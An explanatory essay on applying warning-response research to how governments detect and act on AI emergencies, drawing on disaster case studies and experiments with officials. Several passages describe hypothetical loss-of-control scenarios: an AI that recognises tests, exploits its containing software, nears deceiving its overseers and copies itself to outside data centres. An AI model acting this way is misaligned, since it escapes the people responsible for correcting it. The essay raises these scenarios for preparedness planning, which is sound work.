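# Applying Warning-Response Research to Government Preparedness for AI Emergencies

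## What warning research found, and what an AI emergency is

Warning-response research is the social science of how people receive, interpret and act on warnings of danger. It began in the United States in the 1950s, in a research programme of the National Academy of Sciences, and relies mostly on surveys and interviews with people who had recently faced a flood, a hurricane, an eruption or an industrial accident. Its practical aim is to shorten the time between a warning and a protective action, which is any step that reduces harm from a threat, such as evacuating a town or shutting down a system.

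The gap between receiving a warning and acting on it can be wide. In 2012, officials ordered thousands of New York City residents to evacuate before Hurricane Sandy flooded parts of the city. Few complied, according to *Evacuation During Hurricane Sandy*, a survey by the city's health department, and at least 43 people died.

Governments receive warnings as well as issue them. Scientists warn a health ministry about a new virus, and an AI company may have to tell an agency that someone has stolen its most capable model. The officials who receive these warnings need to understand them, believe them and act in time, as a family in the path of a storm does. Researchers have hardly tested their findings on officials in that position, though, so most conclusions about AI emergencies drawn from this research are inferences from other people and other hazards.

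### The steps from hearing to acting

*Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990), a review of more than 200 studies for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, describes people's response to a warning as a sequence. A person hears the warning, understands it, believes it, recognises that it applies to them, decides what to do, and responds.

People may not hear a warning because they are out of a siren's range or because they filter out sources they have learned to ignore. Understanding, in Mileti and Sorensen's sense, is the meaning a person attaches to the words, which may be far from what the sender intended. One resident takes a flood warning to mean a wall of water, while another pictures ankle-high runoff. Some people treat a 50% chance as certain, and others think it unlikely. Someone can also understand a warning and doubt it, or believe it and still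 conclude that it concerns other people. Personalising a warning means accepting that the danger applies to oneself, one's family or one's group. Even people who decide to act may not do so. For example, a family that has resolved to leave may stay to look for a missing pet.

Each step makes the next more likely. People are more likely to believe a warning they clearly understand, and more likely to act on one they have understood, believed and personalised. There are exceptions, such as a teenager who evacuates to skip school and party with friends in another town. Mileti and Sorensen presented the scheme as a model that still needed testing. They had pieced it together from separate studies, most of which explored a few hypotheses with simple correlations, and they knew of no research that had measured every factor and analysed the entire system at once.

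### Why people mill before they act

People seldom go through these steps only once before acting. In January 2018, Hawaii residents received a text alert saying that a ballistic missile was heading for the islands and telling them to take shelter immediately. The alert was a mistake, and the correction came 38 minutes later. Sarah DeYoung and her colleagues later asked residents what they had done. According to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, most had turned to news outlets and social media and looked at what other people were doing instead of taking shelter at once.

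People who receive a warning look for confirmation before they act on it, which researchers call milling. An expert committee concluded in the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) that this happens whatever the hazard, the technology or the source of the warning. People assume they are safe until the alert arrives, and then have to come to see themselves as at risk. Mileti and Sorensen found that people at this stage have too little information and very rarely too much. They ring relatives, switch channels and want to hear the same message again. They mill less when the warning is specific and repeated and when they already know the hazard, and more when they think they have time.

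Milling takes time that people may not have. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, evacuation began on average 22 minutes after the shaking stopped, according to a survey of evacuees cited in *Using GIS to simulate tsunami evacuation guidance signs for the hearing impaired*. Some evacuees had not known that a tsunami was coming, some had not heard the alert, and some had wanted to find out more first. Families also delay leaving to gather everyone and pack. Checking is still reasonable, because people who succeed in confirming a warning are more likely to eventually do what it recommends. But nobody can predict the moment of impact perfectly, so anyone who confirms first risks having less time than forecast.

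### The Protective Action Decision Model

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) gives the most developed account of what happens between the warning and the response. The model (PADM) grew out of research on households facing environmental hazards. It overlaps with much of Mileti and Sorensen's sequence but gives more weight to what people think about the available actions and about whoever is advising them.

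The process starts with warnings or cues. A cue is something a person sees, hears or feels, or sees others do, that signals danger without an official message, such as a tornado's funnel cloud or neighbours packing their car. Some hazards, such as ionising radiation, give no physical cue. People have to receive information, pay attention to it and understand it before they can weigh it, and any of these steps can fail separately. English-language radio carried the tornado warnings for Saragosa, Texas, so they did not reach residents who routinely listened to Spanish stations. Most listeners who hear a word like "millirem" do not understand it.

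Information that gets through shapes three sets of perceptions. The first concerns the threat, which for households mostly means the death, injury, damage and disruption they expect for themselves. The second concerns the protective actions open to them, including whether an action works, what it costs, and how much skill and cooperation it takes. The third concerns the people and institutions involved, chiefly whether they are expert, trustworthy and responsible for providing protection. Lindell and Perry stress that perceived risk is usually important but that the other perceptions sometimes matter more. *What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?* surveyed people about a hypothetical hurricane and found that the strongest predictors of an intention to leave were the belief that leaving would reduce harm and the perception that staying could get them hurt.

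The household then works through a series of questions. Lindell and Perry describe five decision stages, plus three stages of searching for information, which begin whenever a question has no clear yes or no answer.

| Stage | Question the household faces | What it has once it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk identification | Is there a real threat? | A belief about the threat |
| Risk assessment | Do I need to protect myself? | A motive to act |
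| Protective action search | What could I do? | A set of options |
| Protective action assessment | Which option is best? | A plan, vague or detailed |
| Protective action implementation | Do I have to do it now? | The response itself |
| Information needs assessment | What do I still need to know? | A specific gap to fill |
| Communication action assessment | Where and how can I find out? | A source and a channel |
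| Communication action implementation | Do I need to know now? | The missing information, or a wait |

The last three rows cover milling. The more of these questions a warning leaves unanswered, the more time people spend seeking answers. Lindell and Perry describe a cycle of searching and processing that can continue until it is too late to complete any protective action. Few people follow every stage in order, and a source with great credibility or the power to compel can get immediate compliance without explaining anything.

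Finally, conditions can help or hinder people's response. People who intend to evacuate may lack a car, a safe route or somewhere to go, and parents will probably not leave until they have reached their children. Lindell and Perry think such impediments explain most of the gap between what people intend and what they do. New cues and messages also keep arriving, and they can make a household reconsider an earlier question.

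Support for the model varies by component, and it is weak on timing and cost, which both matter in fast-moving emergencies. Researchers have been better at predicting whether households will evacuate than when, and Lindell and Perry knew of no research on how long the mental part of preparation takes. They also expected costly or demanding protective measures to put people off. The correlations generally ran in that direction but were small and statistically insignificant. The measures studied were cheap ones for earthquakes and similar long-term hazards, so the result is not evidence that cost would matter little to a government deciding whether to switch off a service that millions of people rely on.

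### Five levers

A planner can change five things to get people to act sooner or better: the message, the messenger, the trigger for action, the drills, and the obstacles to acting. The evidence for these is very uneven.

The evidence is strongest on what warning messages should contain. The National Academies committee found repeated evidence that people take timely and appropriate action when a warning tells them what to do, by when, where the danger is, what the hazard could cause, and who is issuing the warning. Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2018), in *Milling and Public Warnings*, tested mobile phone alerts and found that longer messages left people less inclined to search for confirmation than shorter ones. The experiment measured whether people intended to search, so it is better evidence that fuller messages help than of how many minutes they would save. Other researchers told the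 National Academies committee that stressed recipients read only a few words of such alerts, which is hard to reconcile with this finding.

The choice of messenger also matters. Evidence Aid's *Predictors for evacuation prior to disasters caused by natural hazards* summarises a systematic review of 83 studies, which found that the credibility of the source and the strength of government evacuation orders influenced decisions to leave. Mileti and Sorensen write that no single source is credible to everyone, and they advise a mixed panel, such as scientists, officials, a familiar local personality and the Red Cross. The evidence is lopsided, since 71 of the 83 studies came from the United States and most dealt with hurricanes or cyclones.

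A trigger is a condition agreed in advance that, once met, starts a named action. Research on individuals finds that they put things off without one. Many people under a hurricane warning wait until the last minute, and Lindell and Perry judge procrastination to be worse still where nobody can name even an approximate deadline, as with a forecast of a 67% chance of a damaging earthquake within 30 years. This is an indirect reason to decide beforehand when to act, because evidence of delay does not show that a threshold people had agreed to earlier would have moved them. There is less evidence than is commonly assumed that a cautious trigger will produce false alarms that teach people to ignore the next warning. Mensour (2024), in *Factors that influence an individual's decision to evacuate before a hurricane*, summarises a review of 49 hurricane studies by Huang, Lindell and Prater, who found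 that having evacuated unnecessarily did not influence later decisions. The Hawaii alert is a partial exception, because some residents said afterwards that they did not trust their local government to handle future emergencies.

Drills have the most disappointing record relative to how often people recommend them. In *People’s Response to Potential Natural Hazard-Triggered Technological Threats after a Sudden-Onset Earthquake*, a survey in Indonesia, 32.8% of respondents had taken part in a drill or some other disaster-preparedness activity, and taking part had no statistical relationship with evacuating immediately after the earthquake. The survey question didn't separate drills from other activities, so this is only a rough test of drills. Mileti and Sorensen found similarly mixed results in studies of brochures and other public education, with some studies showing a benefit, some harm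 and some no effect. They were more confident that people who already know about a hazard respond better to warnings about it, however they learned about it.

Removing obstacles is easier to justify, since people cannot act on a warning without the means to do so. *The Association between Socioeconomic Status and Race/Ethnicity with Home Evacuation* analysed 11,868 people who lived in Lower Manhattan at the time of the 11 September 2001 attacks. Of those with household incomes under $25,000, 41% reported evacuating their homes, compared with 86% of those with incomes of $150,000 or more. This fits the many reports of people who wanted to leave but had no car or nowhere to go. However, it is a correlation, and income is also related to many other factors, including where in the district a person lived. The figures do not show how many more people would have left if offered transport and somewhere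 to stay.

Similar caution applies to the whole field. *HEvOD*, a database of US hurricane evacuation orders, notes that knowledge of the orders' own effects is still limited because researchers have mostly relied on single cases and on surveys and interviews after the event. Of the 49 studies in the hurricane review, 11 concerned hypothetical storms. The field has found patterns that recur across many events, but it has few experiments to establish causes and fewer still under real danger.

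### What counts as an AI emergency

An AI emergency is a time-critical threat to public safety or national security in which an advanced AI system is a cause or a tool. "Time-critical" means that a late decision would have the same effect as no decision, which excludes harms that officials can study for a year before choosing a policy. There are three types of AI emergency.

Misuse is the most familiar kind of AI emergency because a human attacker uses the AI system as a tool. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a policy paper on the US federal government's readiness, describes two versions. In one, a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model, the numerical values that make up the trained system, and uses them to pose a cybersecurity threat. In the other, users bypass the safeguards of a publicly released model and use it to develop biological weapons.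 Speed matters in both, especially after a theft. Wasil and colleagues warn that leaked or stolen weights may seriously undermine the government's ability to respond.

The second type is loss of control, in which the AI system itself is the source of the danger. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, a company under competitive pressure uses a new AI system to automate much of its own research, and progress speeds up tenfold. Evaluations show that the system can recognise when it is being tested, can find new weaknesses in the software that contains it, and is close to being able to deceive the scientists who oversee it. The company's safety teams fear that it will soon copy itself to a remote data centre. Some employees are worried, but they do not know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. In the terms of warning research, the first failure is that the government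 never hears the warning. A smaller event of the same kind is a control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach limits set by its operator. It may end before it endangers the public, or it may be the first sign of something worse.

In the third type, hospitals, payment networks or power companies come to depend on the same AI system, and if it stops working or gives wrong answers, they all fail together. This can happen without an attacker or a system that evades its operators. Wasil and colleagues did not include such a case in their scenarios, although they note that the White House had ordered agencies to examine the threats AI could pose in critical infrastructure. Of the three types, this type is the closest to emergencies that governments already know, such as a long power cut. The people who must act would also be spread across thousands of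 separate organisations, few of which would understand why the system had failed.

Wasil and colleagues present their scenarios as illustrations of what is plausible, and say that some become much less likely if their assumptions about AI progress are wrong. Their recommendations include two of the five levers: triggers that specify when emergency plans come into force, and regular drills. Their approach draws on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness, whose experts also prepare for threats of uncertain form and timing. Those fields are a sensible source of ideas, but borrowing from them is not evidence that officials who have agreed a trigger will act when it is met. The research on households provides little evidence of that either.

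### A household and a government

When a household receives a warning, the person who believes it can often act on it, but a government divides authority among many people. After a report of a stolen AI model, an analyst in one agency might understand what it means, a minister might have to believe it, a lawyer might have to find the legal power to act on it, and the only people able to shut anything down might work for a private company. The steps that Mileti and Sorensen found one person goes through are then spread over several offices. The process can stop at any handover, for instance because, as they noted of officials, everyone assumes that the decision belongs to someone else.

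It is hard to tell from this alone which household findings also hold for governments and agencies. Personalising looks like a poor fit, since it concerns danger to oneself and one's family, and officials mostly decide about danger to strangers. But Mileti and Sorensen also found that responsibility for others, such as children, gives people a reason to take warnings seriously, and officials have that kind of responsibility in their jobs. It is also unclear whether milling by an agency helps or harms. When an agency spends six hours checking a report, the delay may be as dangerous as a family's last phone call before the flood, or the check may prevent a drastic response to a false report.

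Applying warning research to AI emergencies means extending it from individuals to institutions, and from hurricanes and floods to a hazard that may offer no visible cue and have no precedent. A finding may apply to institutions but not to this kind of hazard. Advice to include clear guidance in a warning, for example, may suit a minister as well as a householder, but be of little use when nobody knows what the right protective action is. The question for each of the five levers is whether it helps a government facing an AI emergency to act in time and, if not, whether emergency managers already have something better for unprecedented hazards.

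## Finding where a warning stalls inside a government

From outside, a government that has ignored a warning can look the same as one that is still checking it or one that has no legal power to act, but these problems need different remedies. Better evidence may help officials who doubt a report, but not those who believe it and cannot make a company shut down a system. Anyone trying to shorten the delay first needs to know which step the warning has reached.

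The PADM is useful here because it separates the steps of responding to a warning. Each step has a rough counterpart in a government, and a stall at each one leaves different signs. However, applying the model to governments rather than households is an analogy that still needs testing.

| Stage in the PADM | Counterpart in a government | How a stall looks from outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Receiving the warning | A contact point with someone on duty | The sender rings several offices and nobody logs the report |
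| Paying attention | A place on a minister's agenda | An agency has acknowledged the report, but no senior official has had a briefing on it |
| Understanding | Staff who can explain the hazard to those who decide | Officials' questions or public statements describe the wrong danger |
| Is there a real threat? | An assessment that the agencies involved accept | Agencies give conflicting accounts or keep asking for more data |
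| Do we need to act? | An agency that accepts the threat as its responsibility | Each agency refers the sender to another |
| What could we do? | A list of options, ideally from an existing plan | Officials meet repeatedly and propose nothing specific |
| Which option is best? | Legal power, staff and money for each option | A proposal waits for a lawyer or the finance ministry |
| Do we have to do it now? | A signed order and people to carry it out | A minister announces a decision and nothing changes at the site |

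Lindell and Perry's three stages of information search can happen during any step in these rows, and a search without a deadline can hold up the warning at that step.

Unlike households, governments keep written records that can show where a warning stalled. As a warning moves through a government, it normally produces a log entry, a briefing note, an assessment, an options paper, a legal opinion and an order. The last document produced shows roughly where the warning stopped. This method works better for an auditor or an insider than for a journalist, because officials often act by telephone and write the record later. In a national security case, the documents may also be secret, so outsiders could mistake a covert response for inaction.

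### From the first report to a signed order

The fourth chapter of Mileti and Sorensen's review covers organisations that received signs of danger and then warned the public late, badly or not at all. The evidence is mostly case histories. In 1990 they knew of only a few analytical case studies of warning organisations and three to four dozen anecdotal ones. Such cases can show that warnings stall at a particular stage, but not how often.

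A warning may never reach the right office. When Mount St Helens erupted in 1980, nobody warned eastern Washington about the ashfall and its consequences. State and local emergency organisations had not worked together beforehand, and people did not know whom to contact. At Buffalo Creek, public officials got no timely alert because the mining company whose waste dam failed did not think that raising the alarm was its job. Staff at an AI company who discover that someone has stolen a model could make the same mistake if they see the theft as a matter for the company's own security team.

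Organisations can fail to attend to what matters even when they receive plenty of information. Before the Mount St Helens eruption, emergency organisations received raw data on earthquakes and the volcano's plume, and while trying to make sense of it they neglected other duties, including warning the public. Mileti and Sorensen write that an overloaded decision-maker may discard some of the information or decide on the basis of something unrelated. Governments are usually short of senior officials' time, so an AI incident report can reach a technical unit and sit there with 40 others without getting a senior official's attention.

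Understanding often fails when technical staff pass a warning to people outside their field. After an explosion at a chemical plant in Taft, Louisiana, company officials recommended evacuating everyone within five miles but did not explain the accident in terms that local officials could use. The local officials did not understand why the distance should be five miles, and the evacuation was late. In 1985, after the Nevado del Ruiz volcano in Colombia erupted, national television told viewers there was no cause for alarm. Several hours later, a mudflow destroyed the town of Armero. Mileti and Sorensen say a poor description of the hazard contributed to the loss of 24,000 lives.

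Officials who understand a warning may still disagree about whether the threat is real. As Hurricane Alicia approached Texas in 1983, the local weather office warned that the storm could turn north and hit Galveston, while the National Hurricane Center concentrated on a landfall further south. Galveston's officials played down the danger, and by the time the storm turned it was too late to evacuate. Officials in Mississauga, Canada, acted before they had settled whether the threat was real. After a train derailed there, they could not establish what it was carrying, and when they found the manifest they doubted its accuracy. They ordered as many as 14 evacuations as new information came in, and 225,000 people left. They were also lucky, because a fire carried the fumes up and over nearby residents.

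The next stages depend on whether officials think they can do anything, which for a government is a matter of legal power, staff and money. Galveston's officials also held back their evacuation warning because they thought there was too little time for everyone to leave. In some US states only the governor can legally issue a warning, and elsewhere it may be a sheriff or a mayor. A city that has spent its emergency fund may hesitate to pay for police overtime.

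Finally, someone has to carry out the decision. Mileti and Sorensen found that organisations mobilise faster when their emergency duties resemble their daily work. A fire service fights fires every week, but an agency that had never ordered a company to disconnect an AI system would have to work out the wording of the order, whom to serve it on and how to check compliance during the emergency.

### Problems that households do not have

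Governments face some delays that families don't. Before officials can argue about how to respond to a warning, they often have to settle who is entitled to take part, whereas a family arguing about whether to leave is just a few people in the same house.

Authority over one hazard may be spread across several bodies, some of them private. Before the large eruption of Mount St Helens, the US Forest Service wanted to clear people from land that a lumber company was harvesting, and the two disagreed over who had the authority to do so. They compromised through a series of revised warning policies. The volcano erupted on a Sunday, when nobody was logging. A similar dispute could follow a report that an AI agent had copied itself to a commercial data centre. The cybersecurity agency and the police might both have legal powers, but only the data centre's owner could reach the machines.

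Competition between agencies can also stall a warning. Mileti and Sorensen write that organisations resist giving up autonomy to join a warning system, and that competition over who is in charge distracts them from their emergency duties. During Hurricane Alicia, the governor of Texas contacted the mayor of Galveston about evacuation, and the mayor may have decided against it early partly because he was reacting against the state's position. If so, a second warning from a more senior source made action less likely. An outside observer would see this kind of stall as two agencies issuing separate statements about the same event, or one of them learning important facts from the press.

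Fear of blame can make officials either more or less willing to warn the public. An unnecessary evacuation may lose an official an election, though it only inconveniences the families who leave. In 1965, local officials in Crescent City, California, faced a tsunami threat and feared a public backlash if they called another evacuation and no wave came. California issued no warning after scientists predicted an earthquake near San Diego, partly because of confusion about legal liability. But liability can also encourage officials to warn people. A jury awarded $16.2 million in punitive damages to 65 residents whom nobody had warned about a dioxin spill. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the governor of Pennsylvania recommended a selective evacuation partly because of outside pressure to show leadership. To predict an official's decision, one therefore has to know which mistake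 the official expects to be blamed for.

Staff turnover is a slower cause of stalled warnings. A family that was flooded last year usually still remembers it, but a government official who agreed a reporting procedure with an AI company may have changed jobs before anyone needs it. Mileti and Sorensen found that in the long gaps between warnings, people become less watchful and forget old agreements and plans, or follow a rule after forgetting the reason for it. They attribute this to the passage of time. Departures probably speed it up, though that is an inference. A typical sign is that the sender's named contact has left and the successor has never heard of the arrangement.

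### Do officials judge risk like everyone else?

The analysis so far has treated the organisation as the unit, but people make its assessments and sign its orders. If they judge risk as the public does, research on the public should help us understand their decisions, at least at the stages that depend on one person's judgement.

The most direct evidence comes from a national survey of US county emergency managers, the local officials who prepare for floods and other disasters. Researchers gave 316 of them hypothetical flood decisions and randomly varied the wording. One group chose between a plan that would certainly lose 75 of 100 threatened houses and a plan with a 75% chance of losing all 100 and a 25% chance of losing none, and 89% took the gamble. When another group saw the same odds described as houses saved, 42% took the gamble. The managers showed this framing effect, in which people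 take more risks to avoid a loss than to secure an equivalent gain, despite their experience with floods.

The managers also responded differently to the same probability depending on how it was written. Among those who read that a destructive flood had a 1 in 10 chance of happening, 68% said they would be likely to activate a costly emergency plan, compared with 43% of those who read that the probability was 0.1. The gap was smaller for a 90% chance. This matters for AI emergencies because early reports are likely to involve low or vague probabilities, where the managers' answers depended most on the format.

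Other counties' decisions had an even larger influence. Given the same high-probability forecast, 51% of managers said they were very likely to activate their plans when neighbouring counties were activating theirs, compared with 14% when the neighbours had decided against it. Following the neighbours may be reasonable, since they may know something the manager does not. But it could also keep several governments from acting because each is watching the others.

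In most experiments, people regret a bad outcome more when they caused it by acting than by doing nothing, but the emergency managers leaned the other way. About 70% said they would dislike failing to prepare for a flood that came more than preparing for one that did not, and 17% said the opposite. Asked about their job security after such a mistake, 27% of those who had failed to act were extremely concerned, compared with 3% of those who had acted unnecessarily. The researchers think this is because preparing for a flood that never comes is still part of an emergency manager's job. They suggest that the pattern may not hold in fields where failing to act goes unnoticed.

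This could matter a great deal for AI. A report of a dangerous system might go first to an emergency management office, whose staff expect blame for doing nothing, or to a regulator or technology ministry, whose staff may expect blame for disrupting a business on weak evidence. The survey included no regulators or technology ministry staff, so the difference is a guess, but it would be easy to test by asking them the same questions.

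The managers also judged decisions by how they turned out. Two groups of 45 read about officials who had activated a plan after the same forecast. When the flood did little damage, 98% rated the decision process better than average and 91% expected the officials' reputations to gain. When the damage was severe, 80% and 58% did. An official who promptly shuts down an AI service can therefore expect to be judged less favourably for the same decision if serious harm still occurs.

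A second paper, on how county emergency managers interpret climate, flood and weather forecasts, also found that managers with substantial experience take shortcuts and respond to the format of a forecast. Its research team overlaps with the first paper's, so its support for the result is not fully independent.

*Managing wildfire events* (Wilson, Winter and colleagues, 2011) reports similar evidence from another agency, based on tests of 206 people at the US Forest Service who had authority to decide how to manage a wildfire. The managers chose the safe option more often when the question described possible gains. They also preferred to reduce short-term risk even at the expense of greater long-term risk, believing they could control the later danger, though more experienced managers did so less. Managers who usually suppressed fires chose suppression more often, especially those with more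 experience.

That last result gives reason to doubt that experienced staff will solve the problem. In the fire service, attachment to normal practice favours stepping in, but it would favour delay with an AI system that hospitals or banks already use, because the normal practice there is to leave it running.

All this evidence is limited because the decisions were hypothetical, and fewer than one in five of the emergency managers who probably received the survey answered it. More importantly, the officials answered as individuals. In a real emergency, their views would go through meetings, lawyers and superiors, which might correct a framing effect or make it worse.

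### Elected politicians

Elected politicians make many of the largest decisions in an emergency. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave experimental decision tasks to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found them at least as prone as citizens to common decision-making errors.

The paper's supplement, *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, gives figures for two of the tasks. In the first, 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens chose between a certain outcome and a gamble in a scenario about a disease. An estimated 41% of politicians and 36% of citizens gambled when the outcomes were described as gains, compared with 80% and 71% when they were described as losses, so the framing effect was about the same size in both groups. Sheffer and Loewen (2018), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by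 Elected Representatives*, ran a modified version with 440 local politicians in the United States, whose answers also shifted with the frame.

The second task showed a clearer difference between politicians and citizens. A government had put $500 million into a loan programme that was supposed to return the full investment but had fallen short. The department running the programme wanted another $100 million to extend it. Of the politicians, 84% voted to extend, compared with 71% of citizens. The politicians' votes did not differ significantly when the shortfall was $200 million rather than $50 million, or when the scenario added that an election was a month away and reporters were asking how they would vote.

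Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency to escalate commitment when facing sunk costs. They are probably right, but voting to extend was not obviously an error. In the scenario, officials projected that the new money would be recovered along with the missing money, so anyone who trusted the projection had a reason to vote yes. Part of the gap may reflect politicians' greater trust in departmental forecasts. The samples were also uneven. In the first round, Conservatives held 54% of the seats but made up 33% of the Canadian politicians interviewed. Either explanation, sunk costs or trust in forecasts, suggests a risk for AI emergencies, because a minister who has spent heavily on an AI system may agree too readily when the department running it asks for more time to fix it.

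Experiments with Danish city councillors found that their political views can affect how they read performance data, which matters for designing remedies. Researchers showed 889 councillors satisfaction figures for two providers of care for older people, one with 83.0% of its users satisfied and the other with 74.7%. The table gave only raw numbers, so respondents had to work out the rates themselves. When the providers were called A and B, the councillors' political views had no clear bearing on their answers. When one was labelled municipal and the other private, councillors whose views best fit the data had a 92% predicted chance of picking the better provider, compared with 57% for those whose views fit it least. Members of the public showed much the same bias.

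The researchers then told some participants that they would have to justify their evaluations. Many studies have found that this makes people more careful, and both groups put more effort into the task. Citizens relied less on their prior attitudes, but politicians relied on them more and gave less weight to the evidence. The researchers suggest that politicians are penalized for appearing inconsistent, so when asked for reasons they may defend their position instead of checking it.

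This illustrates why a remedy that works on the public can fail in government. Requiring a minister to explain in writing why a warning about an AI system did or did not justify action might harden any public position the minister had already taken on AI regulation. The experiments did not cover career officials, who have less of a public record to defend, and they concerned a question Danish parties had fought over for decades. A technical warning that has not yet become a party issue might provoke much less of this reaction.

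### What moves whole organisations to prepare

Surveys of businesses come closer to studying the organisation itself, but they measure preparation for disasters, not responses to warnings. Han and Nigg (2011), in *The Influences of Business and Decision Makers' Characteristics on Disaster Preparedness*, analysed replies from 933 businesses in Santa Cruz County, California, which the Loma Prieta earthquake hit hard in 1989. The questionnaire listed 17 steps, such as buying earthquake insurance, storing water and holding drills. In 1997 the average business had taken 5.59 of them, up from 3.5 before the earthquake.

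Larger firms had done more to prepare, as had those that lost more services, such as electricity and telephones, in 1989. Firms also did more when their owners or decision-makers thought another damaging earthquake was likely and would hurt the business. Firms in good financial health did less, whereas earlier research on chemical companies found that the wealthier ones planned more. The before-and-after comparison should be treated with caution because owners were reporting what they had done eight years earlier, and the survey left out businesses that had since closed, which may have been less prepared.

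Sadiq (2009), in *Mitigating and Preparing for Disasters*, surveyed organisations in and around Memphis, Tennessee, which is near a major fault zone but had not had a recent earthquake disaster. The sample is especially useful because it included public agencies and nonprofit groups as well as companies. Larger organisations and those more concerned about the impact of a disaster had again prepared more. Organisations that reported more obstacles had also taken more steps to prepare, but only up to a point, after which they had taken fewer. One possible explanation is that an organisation discovers the obstacles only once it starts preparing, and that enough of them then stop it.

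Worry about a threat therefore seems to matter for organisations as it does for households, except that in an organisation the worried person has to be someone who controls its time and money. A government that has not yet suffered a damaging AI incident would also lack the experience of loss that seems to have prompted firms in Santa Cruz to prepare, so its preparation would depend much more on whether senior people found the danger believable in advance.

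### Four questions for any finding

These results give a rough test for whether a finding about households is likely to carry over to a government or agency.

1. Does the finding rest on individual judgement? If it does, it probably applies to officials too, as the framing experiments show. A finding about family ties or physical escape has much less claim to apply.
2. Does the organisation have that step? Both households and agencies look for confirmation before acting. Only an agency has to obtain a legal opinion, and household research has nothing to say about how long that takes.
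3. Who bears the cost of acting? A household mostly pays for its own evacuation. An official who shuts down a service imposes the cost on its users and owners, and may take the blame personally. A finding that depends on people weighing their own losses may change or reverse.
4. Has anyone tried it on an organisation? Surveys of individual officials are a partial answer. Evidence from an agency making a real decision, as in the few field trials with city governments and mayors, is a better one.

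The framing effect does well on the first two questions because officials compare options and judge them as individuals. It does less well on the third, because the experiments involved no real costs, and on the fourth, because none of the participants decided as part of an agency. The finding that parents will not leave until they have reached their children fails the first question. A crisis committee may also wait for its last member, but it does so because of a rule about who must be present, which the government can change. The effect of having to justify a decision shows why the third question matters. It improved the judgement of citizens, who had little to lose by changing their minds, but worsened that of politicians, who may have had more to lose.

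Few findings will pass all four questions, and how strict a planner should be depends on how the findings will be used. Stating a probability both as a percentage and as "1 in 10" takes almost no effort, so evidence from individual officials is enough to justify it. A law that gives one agency the power to disconnect an AI system needs stronger evidence, because if the law rests on a finding that does not carry over, the government may discover the mistake only during the emergency.

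## Starting from the emergency arrangements a government already has

A warning that moves through a government without stalling still has to reach people who know what to do with it. For floods, fires and cyberattacks, most governments already have a duty officer, control room staff, and someone in charge with a list of agencies to call. Nobody set up these arrangements for a stolen AI model or an agent that has escaped its operator's control. But emergency managers have long had to plan for events they had not seen before, and their methods are a better starting point than designing new ones.

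### Planning for any cause

All-hazards planning means planning for the functions that every emergency needs, such as command and communication, whatever the cause. A hospital that loses its computers needs staff who can work on paper, a way to send ambulances elsewhere, and someone to tell patients what is happening, whether the cause was a flood, a criminal gang or a faulty AI system. A government that has prepared these functions can start helping before anyone knows what went wrong, which is their main advantage when the hazard has no precedent.

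Warning research partly supports this approach, since the National Academies committee found that people look for confirmation before acting, whatever the hazard. But hazards differ in whether anyone can stop them. Responders to a flood can only limit the harm until the water goes down, while someone may be able to switch an AI system off. General preparations for shelter, transport and communication do not cover how to do that.

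The incident command system is a standard way of organising the people who respond to an emergency. US fire services developed it in the 1970s, after several agencies had fought Californian wildfires without a common structure. One incident commander sets the objectives. Under the commander, an operations section does the work, a planning section tracks the situation and plans the next few hours, a logistics section finds people and equipment, and a finance section records the costs. Each person reports to one supervisor, and every agency uses the same job titles. In a small incident the commander may do all these jobs alone and add sections only as the incident grows. When several agencies have legal authority, their representatives form a unified command and agree on one set of objectives.

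This would help with disputes like the one before the Mount St Helens eruption, when a public agency and a lumber company disagreed over who could clear the land. If an AI agent had copied itself to a commercial data centre, a unified command could bring together the cybersecurity agency, the police and the data centre's owner, and establish within an hour who was deciding what. It would not give any of them new legal powers. Setting it up might also be slow, because officials in a technology ministry or engineers at an AI company may never have used incident command, as fire officers routinely do.

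### The UK's preparations for influenza

Another approach is to predict the most likely emergency and prepare for that one. The UK did this with pandemic influenza, which from 2008 to 2020 topped the national risk register, the government's list of major threats ranked by likelihood and impact. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) cite the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report to argue that the response to Covid-19 was ineffective because the preparations failed to anticipate one of the disease's defining features, its spread by people without symptoms.

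Planners correctly expected a pandemic of a respiratory virus, but they did not expect it to spread from people who felt well. Measures that depend on finding people who are ill, such as asking anyone with a fever to stay at home, do much less against such a virus. A plan for AI could fail in the same way. A government might prepare to trace foreign hackers who steal a model, and then face a model that had copied itself to outside computers, with no intruder to trace.

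One case cannot show how much better the UK would have done with broader plans. Preparing for a specific scenario also makes sense when a hazard returns in much the same form, as hurricanes do. AI emergencies have no record of recurring this way. Expert forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that even the most probable scenario is unlikely to happen as predicted.

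Ranking by likelihood can also remove a hazard from the list. Mengesha and colleagues write that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment, which underlies the register, excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 years. They cite sources from 2018 and 2021 for these cut-offs, which may have changed since. In 2023 the Royal Academy of Engineering, which had reviewed the assessment's methods, recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and paying more attention to how risks depend on one another.

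### Asking what a government must be able to do

In capability-based planning, officials describe a wide range of emergencies without first ranking them by likelihood, list what the government would have to do in each, and identify the abilities that many of them require. In one of Mengesha and colleagues' examples, an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Nobody can say how likely that is, but officials can establish now who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need to stop the model.

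Some governments already plan this way on a national scale. The US Department of Homeland Security derived its Target Capabilities List, published in 2007, from 15 National Planning Scenarios. The UK's National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities in 2026. The results depend heavily on the scenarios planners choose. Twelve of the 15 US scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the list towards terrorist threats. These mid-2000s scenarios were still shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

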